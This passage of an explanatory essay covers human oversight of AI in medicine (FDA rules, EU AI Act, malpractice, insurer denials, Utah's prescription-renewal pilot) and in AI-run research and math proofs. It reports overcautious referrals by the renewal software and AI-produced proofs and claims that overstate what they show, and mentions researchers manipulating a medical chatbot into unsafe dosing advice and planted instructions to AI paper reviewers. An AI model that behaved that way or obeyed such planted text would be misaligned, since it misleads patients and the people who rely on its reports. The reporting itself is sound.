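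Device approval, malpractice law and payment rules can also keep clinicians signing off on a system's work after their review is no longer needed. Different people have the power to change each one.

### Device approval, prescribing and payment

US law requires less proof for software that a doctor supervises. Congress has excluded some advisory software from the definition of a medical device, so the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not review it. *Health AI, System Performance, and Physicians in the Loop* (Price, 2024) explains how the FDA defined the limits of this exemption in October 2022. Exempt software can't handle urgent decisions, because a doctor in a hurry would rely on it, and it can't offer only one recommendation, because she would tend to defer to it. It also has to show her enough information to judge its advice.

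A developer whose software works from patient records can therefore either prove to the FDA that the software works alone or avoid that requirement by promising that a doctor will review its advice. Promising review is far cheaper, so the exemption gives companies a financial reason to keep a doctor in the loop whether or not she improves the result. The exemption protects patients only if the doctor has the time and inclination to review the advice, and Price doubts that she does.

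Congress could narrow the exemption, and the FDA can change how it interprets which systems qualify. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) summarises Price's longer-term proposal that developers test their systems with minimal oversight by clinicians, and that experts audit random samples once the systems are in use. Such tests would show a hospital what it loses or gains by no longer requiring a clinician's signature.

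State legislatures control prescribing and practice laws, which protect patients from unqualified people and doctors from competition. These laws already allow some refills without a doctor's approval. In Utah, a pharmacist can dispense an emergency refill of a non-controlled drug without asking the prescriber, for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. Most states allow something similar, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). Doctors have therefore not had to approve every renewal, but a licensed person has.

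Payment rules also keep clinicians in the decision, though less visibly. American insurers mostly pay for care through numbered billing codes maintained by the American Medical Association (AMA), the country's largest doctors' organisation. Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, sets a price for each code based on the clinician's work, the running costs and the cost of malpractice insurance. A service that no clinician performs has no clinician's work to price, and often has no code at all. The system can adapt, as it did in 2021 when the diabetic eye test got its own code, but Axios reports that the broader question of how to pay for AI care remains largely unaddressed. The AMA, whose members' incomes depend on how that question is settled, insists that doctors must stay in the loop.

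Insurers have good reason to be cautious about payment. Software can produce a million reports for very little, and an insurer that paid a doctor's fee for each would soon run out of money. Axios' *AI doctors without guardrails* (2026) reports a forecast by the research firm PitchBook that extra diagnoses and treatment will add $5.9 trillion to US medical costs by the late 2030s, and that costs will fall only when insurers tie payment to outcomes. The figure is speculative, but the mechanism is plausible. A clinic that receives a fixed sum per patient doesn't need a billing code for each reading, but it has a financial incentive to provide too little care.

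### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, but it does not require a person to approve every case. The oversight measures must fit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output in any particular situation, and stop the system.

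Article 14 requires people to approve each case only when software identifies people remotely, for instance by picking a face out of a crowd. Two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Because lawmakers did not extend this requirement to other systems, software that clears low-risk mammograms, as in the Spanish AITIC study, could probably meet Article 14 if staff could retrieve any exam, reverse the result and switch the software off. Staff would then be on the loop, with strong system-level control.

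The duties have not started. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that a later law postponed them. For uses that the Act lists by name, such as software that triages emergency patients, the start moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices, it moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A European hospital that requires a signature on every scan today must therefore have another reason, such as national medical law, the terms of the device's approval, or the EU's separate privacy rules on automated decisions.

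### Who takes the blame

Price (2025) argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* that leaving final responsibility with the physician poorly reflects how medicine now works. Growing evidence suggests that clinicians are badly prepared to check AI. In an interview with the University of Michigan Law School, Price adds that many are too busy to double-check, that others never learned how, and that there may be no clinician at all where AI could help most.

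If the law still holds the doctor responsible, she can take the blame for a system's errors without making it safer. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. In the earlier example of software that is right 95% of the time, the reviewer who overrode it on moderate evidence would sign about 53 wrong answers in every 1,000 cases, compared with 50 from the software alone.

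Holding doctors liable is defensible because they carry insurance, patients can find them, and fear of a lawsuit may make them careful. But that fear only helps with things a person can control. Unlike a doctor, the hospital and the developer can retrain the software and see its errors across thousands of patients.

Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. In its memorandum, Utah's AI office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for prescription renewals, which would make the company responsible for its software. Yet the agreement also provides for doctors who serve only as the named prescriber on a renewal. The licensing division promises not to discipline them, but patients keep all their legal remedies, so a patient could presumably still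 sue a doctor who never saw the decision.

### How malpractice law could push doctors out

In a 2019 *Arizona Law Review* article, *When AIs Outperform Doctors*, Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau predicted the opposite problem. Courts judge a doctor against the standard of care, roughly what a competent doctor would do. Froomkin and his colleagues argue that once software is demonstrably better at a diagnosis, the standard will require its use, and a hospital that relies on people instead will lose lawsuits.

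A doctor who overrules the software will also take a serious legal risk. If the software is right 95% of the time on a yes-or-no question, the doctor is right 85% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the software will be right in 77% of those. A patient's lawyer could put that figure to a jury. A sensible doctor would therefore stop overruling the software, and a sensible hospital would then question whether to keep paying her to review its decisions.

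Froomkin and colleagues think patients might do better at first, but they worry that hospitals would then need and train fewer diagnosticians. New medical records would increasingly contain only the machine's diagnoses and the treatments that followed. If the software always misread some set of symptoms, no doctor would be trying anything else, and the records used to train its successor would contain the same mistake. They call this a diagnostic monoculture. They propose redefining the standard of care to require meaningful participation by a physician, and they accept that this would be expensive because hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctor.

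The prediction about lawsuits is plausible, but it depends on courts agreeing that a system is better, and the evidence on that is still disputed. Judges or legislators could also change the legal standard in either direction. The proposed remedy of keeping a doctor in every diagnosis is less convincing, because a doctor who sees the machine's answer and signs it adds little independent information to the records. Avoiding a monoculture requires people who sometimes diagnose without seeing the machine's answer, and follow-up to establish what the patient really had. Froomkin and colleagues suggest that a corps of medical researchers may be necessary to audit the machines, and they discuss a tax on machine diagnosis to pay for expert radiologists. Having doctors read a random few per cent of cases unaided would cost much less than involving a doctor in all of them.

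Price and Froomkin describe different stages. While nobody can say whether the software is better than the doctor, she attracts blame for signing off on its output, but once it is clearly better, she attracts blame for relying on her own judgment instead.

### Insurance denials

Some rules require a human decision because the machine's owner profits from its mistakes. American health insurers, for example, often decide whether care is medically necessary before they agree to pay for it, and each wrong refusal saves them money.

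In 2023 ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims in two months after software flagged a mismatch between the patient's diagnosis and the test. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each claim. Cigna defended the system as a way to handle routine claims faster. The blog post *Your Doctor's AI Is Listening* (2026) summarises the class actions that patients have since brought against Cigna, UnitedHealth and Humana. All three allege that insurers used software to refuse care in bulk without properly reviewing each patient's situation.

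The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that reviewers reversed about 90% of the refusals that patients appealed, but that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth says the software only guides its staff. If the complaint is right, 100,000 refusals would lead to 200 appeals and 180 reversals, so at least 0.18% of refusals were wrong. The share of all refusals that were wrong could be lower than 90%, because patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. An independent review of a few hundred randomly chosen refusals would give a much better estimate than the appeals can.

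California responded with the Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025. Only a licensed physician or other qualified professional, not software, may deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. The insurer's software must also use the patient's own history, not only data about groups. Arizona and several other states have passed similar laws.

These laws protect patients well because they require a human decision before an insurer can refuse care, while still letting insurers use software to speed up approvals. If the required doctors are slow or scarce, the insurer has a reason to hire more. But when the same requirement applies to a prescription renewal, the patient can't get the drug until a doctor approves it, so the patient bears the delay.

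However, Cigna's refusals already had doctors' names on them. A law that specifies who must decide won't achieve much if a 1.2-second review counts as a decision. Regulators would also need to see how long reviewers spend on each case and how often independent reviewers disagree with them.

### Utah's pilot

Staged permission means removing case-by-case approval step by step as measured performance meets set limits. Utah is attempting this in a pilot where software renews prescriptions. A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks the prescription against Surescripts, a network of dispensing records, and asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies and new illnesses. It can renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days, but can't start a new drug or change a treatment. The list excludes controlled substances and injections. Unclear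 cases go to a doctor, and the patient or pharmacist can ask for one at any time.

In the pilot, doctors check each renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they check every renewal afterwards, and from then on they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Oversight thus shifts from a human in the loop to mostly system-level control.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the first five months' results. Of every 100 requests, the software recommended renewing 72 and referred 28 to a doctor. Reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and asked for more information on the rest, which went to a second doctor. One or the other approved 97%, leaving about 2 renewals in every 100 requests that neither accepted. Doctors thought about 9 of the 28 referrals were overcautious.

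The 97% figure overstates the software's performance because the second doctor saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so a second opinion could raise the approval rate but not lower it. The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. The article doesn't give the number of cases. After seven months the pilot was still in its first phase, so either few patients had used it or the state had kept the phase open beyond 250.

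The published agreement lists what Doctronic must measure, including approval rates and agreement with doctors, but gives no figure that any of these has to reach before the next phase. So officials will have to decide what counts as good enough after they have seen the results. The 12-month term runs from signing, so it ends in late October 2026 unless the state grants the single extension that the agreement allows.

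Critics have wanted to stop the pilot much sooner. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. Eleven of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot, partly because patients who don't see a doctor may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that a doctor still reviewed every renewal. This is a fair answer for the first phase but doesn't cover the later ones. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer group, objects to the later shift from continuous to occasional human review.

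Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) reports that security researchers have also tricked Doctronic's public chatbot into tripling a dose of pain medication and recommending methamphetamine. The renewal system has safeguards that the chatbot lacks, and it can't increase a dose that way or prescribe methamphetamine, so the finding matters more as a sign of how the underlying software responds to manipulation.

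A harder dispute concerns medical records. Dispensing data show which drugs a patient collected, but not her kidney function or a new diagnosis. The state's AI office considered requiring patients to either give access to their full records or have a free video visit before renewal. It instead recommended that Doctronic encourage these steps and record why patients decline. The office noted that about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and that pharmacists, online clinics and busy doctors also often renew prescriptions with little information.

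The comparison is reasonable, but the office also admits that missing records matter most for patients with long-term illness, and those are the patients the pilot serves. The office's argument relies on the claim that the drug list excludes anything that needs routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes requiring recent laboratory results for two anticoagulants, an antiplatelet drug and a diuretic on that list, and removing the heart drug flecainide. These changes are sensible, and they suggest that the original list was too permissive.

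Doctronic's founders say the status quo is the biggest risk, because 125,000 Americans die each year from not taking their medication as prescribed. One founder attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty in getting prescriptions, including being unable to afford them. That would be about 37,500 deaths a year, or roughly 375 in Utah, which has about 1% of the country's population. A renewal service for 190 drugs could prevent only some of these.

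After three months, the state reported on its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet and no reports of serious safety incidents. Such incidents could still have occurred, because medical AI's errors often go unnoticed, according to *Monitoring, Oversight, and Learning in Medical AI* (Price, 2026).

### What a clean record proves

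The earlier rule for trials that record no harm, an upper limit of 3/*n*, also applies to doctors' reviews, and it is easy to derive. Suppose doctors review *n* renewals and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, and errors are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper limit is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the logarithm of (1 − *p*) is about −*p*. So *np* ≈ 3, and

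upper limit on the error rate ≈ 3/*n*

This calculation assumes that the reviewers notice every error. If they notice only a share *c*, the limit rises to 3/(*cn*).

| Reviewed cases with no errors found | Upper limit if reviewers notice every error | Upper limit if they notice half |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 0.48% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.02% |

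Utah's first phase could therefore rule out an error rate of one in 50 renewals, provided the reviewers are alert, but not one in 100. The upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/*n* if reviewers find one error and 6.3/*n* if they find two.

A small trial can easily miss rare errors. A trial of 250 patients has a 78% chance of missing a fault that affects one patient in 1,000, and a trial of 1,250 still has a 29% chance of missing it. A regulator might accept that risk if the fault causes a rash, but 3,000 cases without an error are far too few if it causes a fatal bleed.

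Clustered errors are a worse problem, because the formula assumes that every case has the same chance of going wrong. With 190 drugs and 250 patients, each drug gets an average of 1.3 patients, and some get none. If the software mishandles flecainide and one patient in 500 takes it, there is a 61% chance that none of the first 250 patients take it, and a clean record would then provide no evidence about that drug. Even ten clean cases for a drug leave an upper limit of 26% on the software's error rate for that drug.

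Repeat customers create clusters too. Doctronic says many patients come back for a second or third prescription. If 400 patients account for 1,000 renewals, and a misunderstanding about a patient makes all of that patient's renewals wrong, the reviewers have only 400 independent cases. The upper limit then rises from 0.3% to 0.75%.

Doctors review an even smaller share of renewals in the final phase. If they review a random 5%, they will see, on average, one in every 20 errors. It would be better to review every renewal of a drug until that drug has its own track record, and to sample common, low-risk drugs lightly. Reviewers could also check renewals that doctors approved, mixed in with the rest and unlabeled. Nobody has good national data on how carefully doctors review refills, so a 1% error rate could be worse than ordinary practice or much better.

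### Judging software as doctors are judged

In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which explores assessing these systems somewhat as doctors are assessed. The paper changes no policy, and the agency is taking comments until 19 October. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through FDA review, describes it in detail in *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

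The paper ranks a system's risk on two scales: how independently it acts, and how much harm a wrong answer could do. A system that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat on its own ranks below one that starts a clot-dissolving stroke treatment on its own. Adding advice to talk to a doctor doesn't make an instruction to a patient count as less directive, so a company couldn't lower its system's risk rating that way.

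Developers would begin with laboratory tests of up to ten abilities, including spotting emergencies, calculating doses and admitting uncertainty. They would then confirm the results in conditions closer to real care. One option is shadow deployment, in which the software handles real cases but nobody acts on its answers. This suits staged permission because a developer could collect thousands of reviewed cases before any patient depended on the software. Sending too many people to emergency care would count as a failure, which should discourage the overcaution that Utah's reviewers found.

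The FDA is also asking whether to accept more uncertainty before a product launches in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, whose clients would save money, strongly supports this. Monitoring gathers evidence faster than a trial and can detect faults that appear only after an update. But the patients whose cases supply the evidence are also exposed to the product's errors, so the trade makes most sense where a mistake is easy to spot and reverse.

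In a 2026 *JAMA* article, Alon Bergman went further with Wachter and Emanuel, who disagree about whether AI should practise without doctors. They call for licensing AI systems much as doctors are licensed because, Axios reports, they consider the rules for drugs and devices "ill suited to adaptive, general-purpose systems". A licence could limit a system to certain tasks, require a period of supervision and come up for renewal. A licensed system could also renew prescriptions lawfully, which would solve the problem that Utah sidestepped.

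The comparison with doctors is weaker when something goes wrong. Suspending a doctor affects only her patients, but suspending a widely used system would interrupt care everywhere it is used, so regulators would hesitate unless clinics kept enough staff to take over. The threat of losing a licence can deter a doctor but not software, so the company has to face fines, lost sales or malpractice claims that its terms of service can't cap at $200.

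## How human direction and checking set the pace of AI-run research

Researchers don't need a license, so a company can set an AI system to work on an open problem in mathematics and publish the answer the next day without anyone's permission. People still make many of the decisions, but mostly because the systems can't yet work without human help, or because other scientists won't rely on a result that nobody has checked.

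A research project has roughly four steps. Someone chooses a question, someone runs the experiments or finds the proof, someone checks the result, and then the field accepts or rejects it. Acceptance usually depends on peer review, in which other researchers judge a paper for a journal or conference, and on authors taking responsibility for what they wrote. Inside AI companies, machines now do much of the second step. People still choose most of the questions, and work has started to pile up at the checking step.

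### What the companies report

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had built an automated research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the company's research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day a person worked. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* treats the figure as a measure of how much work people hand over, not of how many researchers the agents could replace. That seems right, since an agent can spend many hours on an experiment that turns out to be useless.

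OpenAI's figures on human help are more informative. Over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention. If every intervention was necessary, agents left alone would have succeeded less than half as often on these tasks. But researchers probably intervened sometimes because they had changed their minds, and OpenAI did not withhold help from a random share of tasks to measure how much it mattered. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

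OpenAI says people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. Its usage data fit this account, because high-level planning makes up a tiny fraction of what the agents write.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its own measure the same month. It said that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models made the ratings. gentic.news summarises an earlier Anthropic comparison, in which the best model picked a better next step than the human researcher 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% of the time by April 2026. Picking the next step is a much smaller decision than choosing what to study, but a company that believed these numbers would have some reason to let the model pick next steps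 without asking the researcher.

### A test graded by people who had done the work

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested an AI agent without relying on the companies' own measures. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, they gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful processors, and told it to write a paper good enough for the conference. The agent couldn't look up the original findings because they weren't public. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's version.

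Both graders rejected the papers, giving them 2 and 1 on a six-point scale. The agents had done all the engineering, repairing crashing machines, running hundreds of experiments and producing finished documents. Yet 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected errors that the agents couldn't resolve.

Their judgment was much worse. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after quick tests on small or artificial data, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

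The agents could also consult AI reviewers. In about fifteen rounds, the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it pointed out many of the flaws that the human graders later found. But it listed serious flaws alongside minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A researcher who checked in on the second day could have spent perhaps an hour and told an agent that it had too little data.

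The test covered only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan to test newer models. The agents' engineering work suggests that people could safely let a machine run experiments sooner than they could let it choose which experiments are worth running.

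### Robots at the bench

The same question about judging results arises in laboratories where software designs experiments and robots carry them out. In 2023 the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Chemists at Princeton University and University College London re-examined its measurements and concluded that the lab had discovered no new materials. They found the automated reading of the X-ray patterns unreliable, and most of the supposed discoveries were probably known compounds with their atoms arranged less regularly. Their check, done after publication, took longer than the experiments.

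Some laboratory work is easier to check than the A-Lab's. In early 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported that GPT-5 had designed about 36,000 reactions for a robotic laboratory and cut the cost of producing a protein by about 40%. The laboratory could measure how much protein each reaction made, so nobody had to approve each result before the software planned the next round. The A-Lab's software had to determine whether a substance was new, which takes much more judgment.

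### When checking can't keep up

Faster machines move the delay to whatever people still do. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review has become the constraint inside Anthropic, and the company calls this a textbook case of Amdahl's law. The law comes from computer engineering. If a share *p* of a project's time goes to a step that AI makes *k* times faster, then

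speed-up of the whole project = 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*]

Suppose writing code takes 60% of a project's time and AI does it ten times faster. The project would then go about 2.2 times faster. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the project could go only 2.5 times faster, because reviewing and deciding would still take as long as before. Clinics that require a specialist to read every scan face the same kind of limit.

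The clearest example so far comes from mathematics. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had posed roughly 4,000 problems and published the results it judged significant, in 372 related groups. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

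Checking is far slower. If a specialist needed 40 hours to referee each manuscript, which is not much for a difficult proof, the whole set would take one person 28,880 hours, or about 16 years of full-time work. Few people are qualified to read any given manuscript.

Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. Those 17 are about 2.4% of the total. The true share with errors is probably higher, because readers had barely started. Some manuscripts may never get a proper reading. ACS's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) quotes a senior mathematician who found the paper on one of his favourite problems so unintelligible that he would have thrown it away as a journal editor.

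### How a machine can referee a proof

Mathematicians can check proofs without a human referee by using Lean, a programming language in which a person or an AI writes out a theorem and its proof in exact logical form. A small part of Lean, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the axioms or from results it has already checked, and rejects the proof if any step doesn't.

A referee may miss a gap late in a long proof, but Lean's kernel applies the same rules to every line. In the earlier formula, a reviewer's usefulness depended on how many errors she corrects and how many right answers she spoils. On individual proof steps, Lean catches almost every error and rejects no valid step that is fully written out.

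Formal verification is also fast. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that formalising and verifying the solution took another 17 hours. Human referees can take months or years to check a major proof.

Some proofs are too long for any person to check. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had found a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, the best-known unsolved problem about prime numbers, with Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* reports that he published it as about 17 million lines of Lean. The non-profit that develops Lean ran the checker and declared "full confidence" in the proof the next day. Lean has had bugs, but programmers have written its kernel in several languages, and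 different versions are unlikely to share a bug. A rule that a person must read every proof before mathematicians accept it would exclude this one indefinitely.

Human authors can benefit too. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) explains how he uses AI and Lean to verify his own papers and gives instructions for other mathematicians.

### What the check does not cover

Lean checks whether a proof establishes the formal statement, but that statement may not match what the mathematician meant. In the Xena post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives the example of a two-line attempt to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. The attempt uses Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the formal version is false.

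This mistake would come to light because nobody could prove the false statement. The opposite mistake, writing a statement that is trivially true, is more dangerous because Lean would accept its proof. For example, any claim about "every even number that is also odd" is true, since there are no such numbers. A programmer who accidentally adds contradictory conditions to a hard theorem could get a proof that passes Lean's check without proving the intended theorem.

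Someone therefore has to read the statement and every definition it relies on. Buzzard's largest example is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof runs to thousands of pages. The company Axiom has a machine-checked version, and the file containing the statement depends on more than 250,000 lines of code. Only about 5,600 of those lines, or 2%, hold the crucial definitions, but Buzzard had not yet met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of one important family of groups.

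Buzzard counts 290 results from OpenAI's manuscripts that came with Lean code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove an algebra conjecture that has been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. The other 252 or so results, roughly a third of the number of manuscripts, have code that at least states the main theorem. Buzzard has no reason to think that the remaining checks would fail, but says that in many cases nobody has done them systematically.

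The three withdrawn papers had no Lean code. According to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the work to be correct or fixable, but he worries about the proofs without a Lean check, which make up more than half of the total.

A correct Lean proof also doesn't show that the written proof beside it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a faulty argument that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. The argument factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)² instead of (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). When asked to turn the argument into Lean, the chatbot used the right factors, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only the successful check would think the original argument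 was sound.

They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes work. In one estimate, the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function where the Lean code uses five, so the code proves something weaker than the paper claims. They take no position on whether the paper is right. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. Someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can rely on the code, but a mathematician who wants to use the paper's techniques still has to check them.

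A shared library of trusted definitions would reduce the remaining human work. According to UA.News' *AxiomMath announces verification of the Stacks Project*, Axiom has put about 7,654 pages of the Stacks Project, a large reference work in algebra and geometry, into roughly 16 million lines of Lean. But Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that rushing to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. Their caution seems sensible, because later proofs would inherit any wrong definition in the library, and Lean would not flag it.

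### A proof that waited for approval

On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics underlying particle physics, exists as a consistent mathematical object. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while five physicists decided what to do with it. The physicists said they wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. OpenAI imposed this human decision requirement on itself.

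The physicists later released the Lean code with their own assessment. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a scathing blog post on the website of Columbia University's mathematics department, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence that the official description of the million-dollar problem specifically excludes. It adds that within hours of the release, other groups were using AI agents to write explanations similar to the document the committee was still withholding.

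If the post is right, the human check added some weeks and did not prevent a misleading announcement. The committee controlled the proof, but OpenAI had already published the claim. An expert could have checked the claim against the official problem in far less time than it would take to check the proof.

People also catch problems that Lean can't detect. According to Scientific American, experts who read ten results OpenAI announced in August found that two of the most exciting used earlier ideas without properly citing them. A year before, The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reported a mathematician's finding that GPT-5's "solutions" to ten open problems were already in the literature.

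Human readers sometimes find more in an AI-written proof than the company claimed. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу* reports that in December, outside researchers noticed that one of OpenAI's proofs settled a harder computer science problem than the one the model had been given.

### Peer review and authorship

Peer review was unreliable before AI. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments, in 2014 and 2021, in which NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the process had been repeated. Half of the disagreements, or an eighth of all papers, would be papers that the first committee accepted and the second rejected. If a conference accepts a quarter of its papers, that eighth is half of the accepted papers.

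A process this noisy is easy to exploit when papers cost little to produce. If a weak paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, a company that submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of getting at least one in, and it need not mention the others. A single accepted AI paper is therefore little evidence of how well a system does research.

Funders and journals have mostly responded with limits on AI use. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health, the country's main funder of medical research, barred peer reviewers from using generative AI on grant applications, largely to keep the applications confidential. In 2025 it limited each researcher to six applications a year, after one person had submitted more than 40 in a single round. The cap limits reviewers' workload without requiring them to guess which applications AI wrote. *Nature* and *Science* don't list AI as an author because it can't take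 responsibility for the work.

OpenAI itself is the author of its manuscripts and can take responsibility for them. In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman calls this highly unusual. A company can correct its errors, as OpenAI did within a day, but readers can't ask an anonymous employee what a lemma was for, and credit becomes harder to settle. Two mathematicians working on Navier–Stokes, one of them Alpöge, accused OpenAI of using their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) points to the wider worry that researchers may not be able to use these companies' tools safely for unpublished work.

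AI may be more useful as an assistant to reviewers than as a replacement. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, another large machine-learning conference, an AI gave some reviewers comments on vague or mistaken passages in their reviews, and 27% of them revised what they had written, though people still made the decisions. The test by Kirgis and colleagues gives a reason for caution about giving AI a larger role, because one AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the experts scored 1 and 2 out of 6. The other tools were much harsher, but neither paper was good, so their rejections don't show whether they could recognise a good one. AI reviewers can also be manipulated. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* covers published papers that contain instructions to AI reviewers.

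### Does anyone have to understand the result?

Some scientists object to AI-run research even when its results are right. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett argued in *Nature* in 2024 that AI tools can lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, because the tools can make scientists overestimate their understanding and can steer a field towards the questions that suit the tools.

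In a 2025 essay, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who also worked on the test of Opus 4.8, argued that AI could slow science down. Researchers already publish far more papers than they used to without a matching increase in progress. If researchers are held up by absorbing results rather than producing them, more papers make the delay worse. OpenAI's release is at least consistent with this, since producing its results took hours and understanding them may take years.

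72news.ru's *FT* (2026), a Russian summary of a Financial Times article, reports that number theorist Dongryul Kim said OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture had spared him some technical difficulties in his own work. He also doubted that anyone understood the proof. Ana Caraiani of Imperial College London said that mathematics had always been about building and understanding structures, not only proving results.

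A trial can show that a drug helps without showing why. Doctors gave patients aspirin for more than 70 years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works, and waiting for that explanation would not have helped people with headaches. If an AI designed a cure that no scientist could explain, withholding it for that reason would put other people's curiosity ahead of the patients' health.

The reply is strong, but it covers only results whose benefits people can measure. A drug that nobody can explain can still pass a trial and help the people who take it. Many theorems, however, are useful only to people who understand them, so an unreadable proof gives mathematicians only part of what they wanted. Understanding also has practical value in medicine. Learning how aspirin works helped researchers see why small daily doses prevent blood clots, and a doctor who knows how a drug works can better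 predict which patients it will harm.

People can use a result before they have an explanation for it. A hospital can use a drug while scientists study it, and mathematicians can rely on a verified theorem while they look for a proof they can follow. The harder question is who will pay for the explanation once the answer is available. One start is the money that OpenAI has promised for workshops and conferences on its results, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

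### Slowing AI research on purpose

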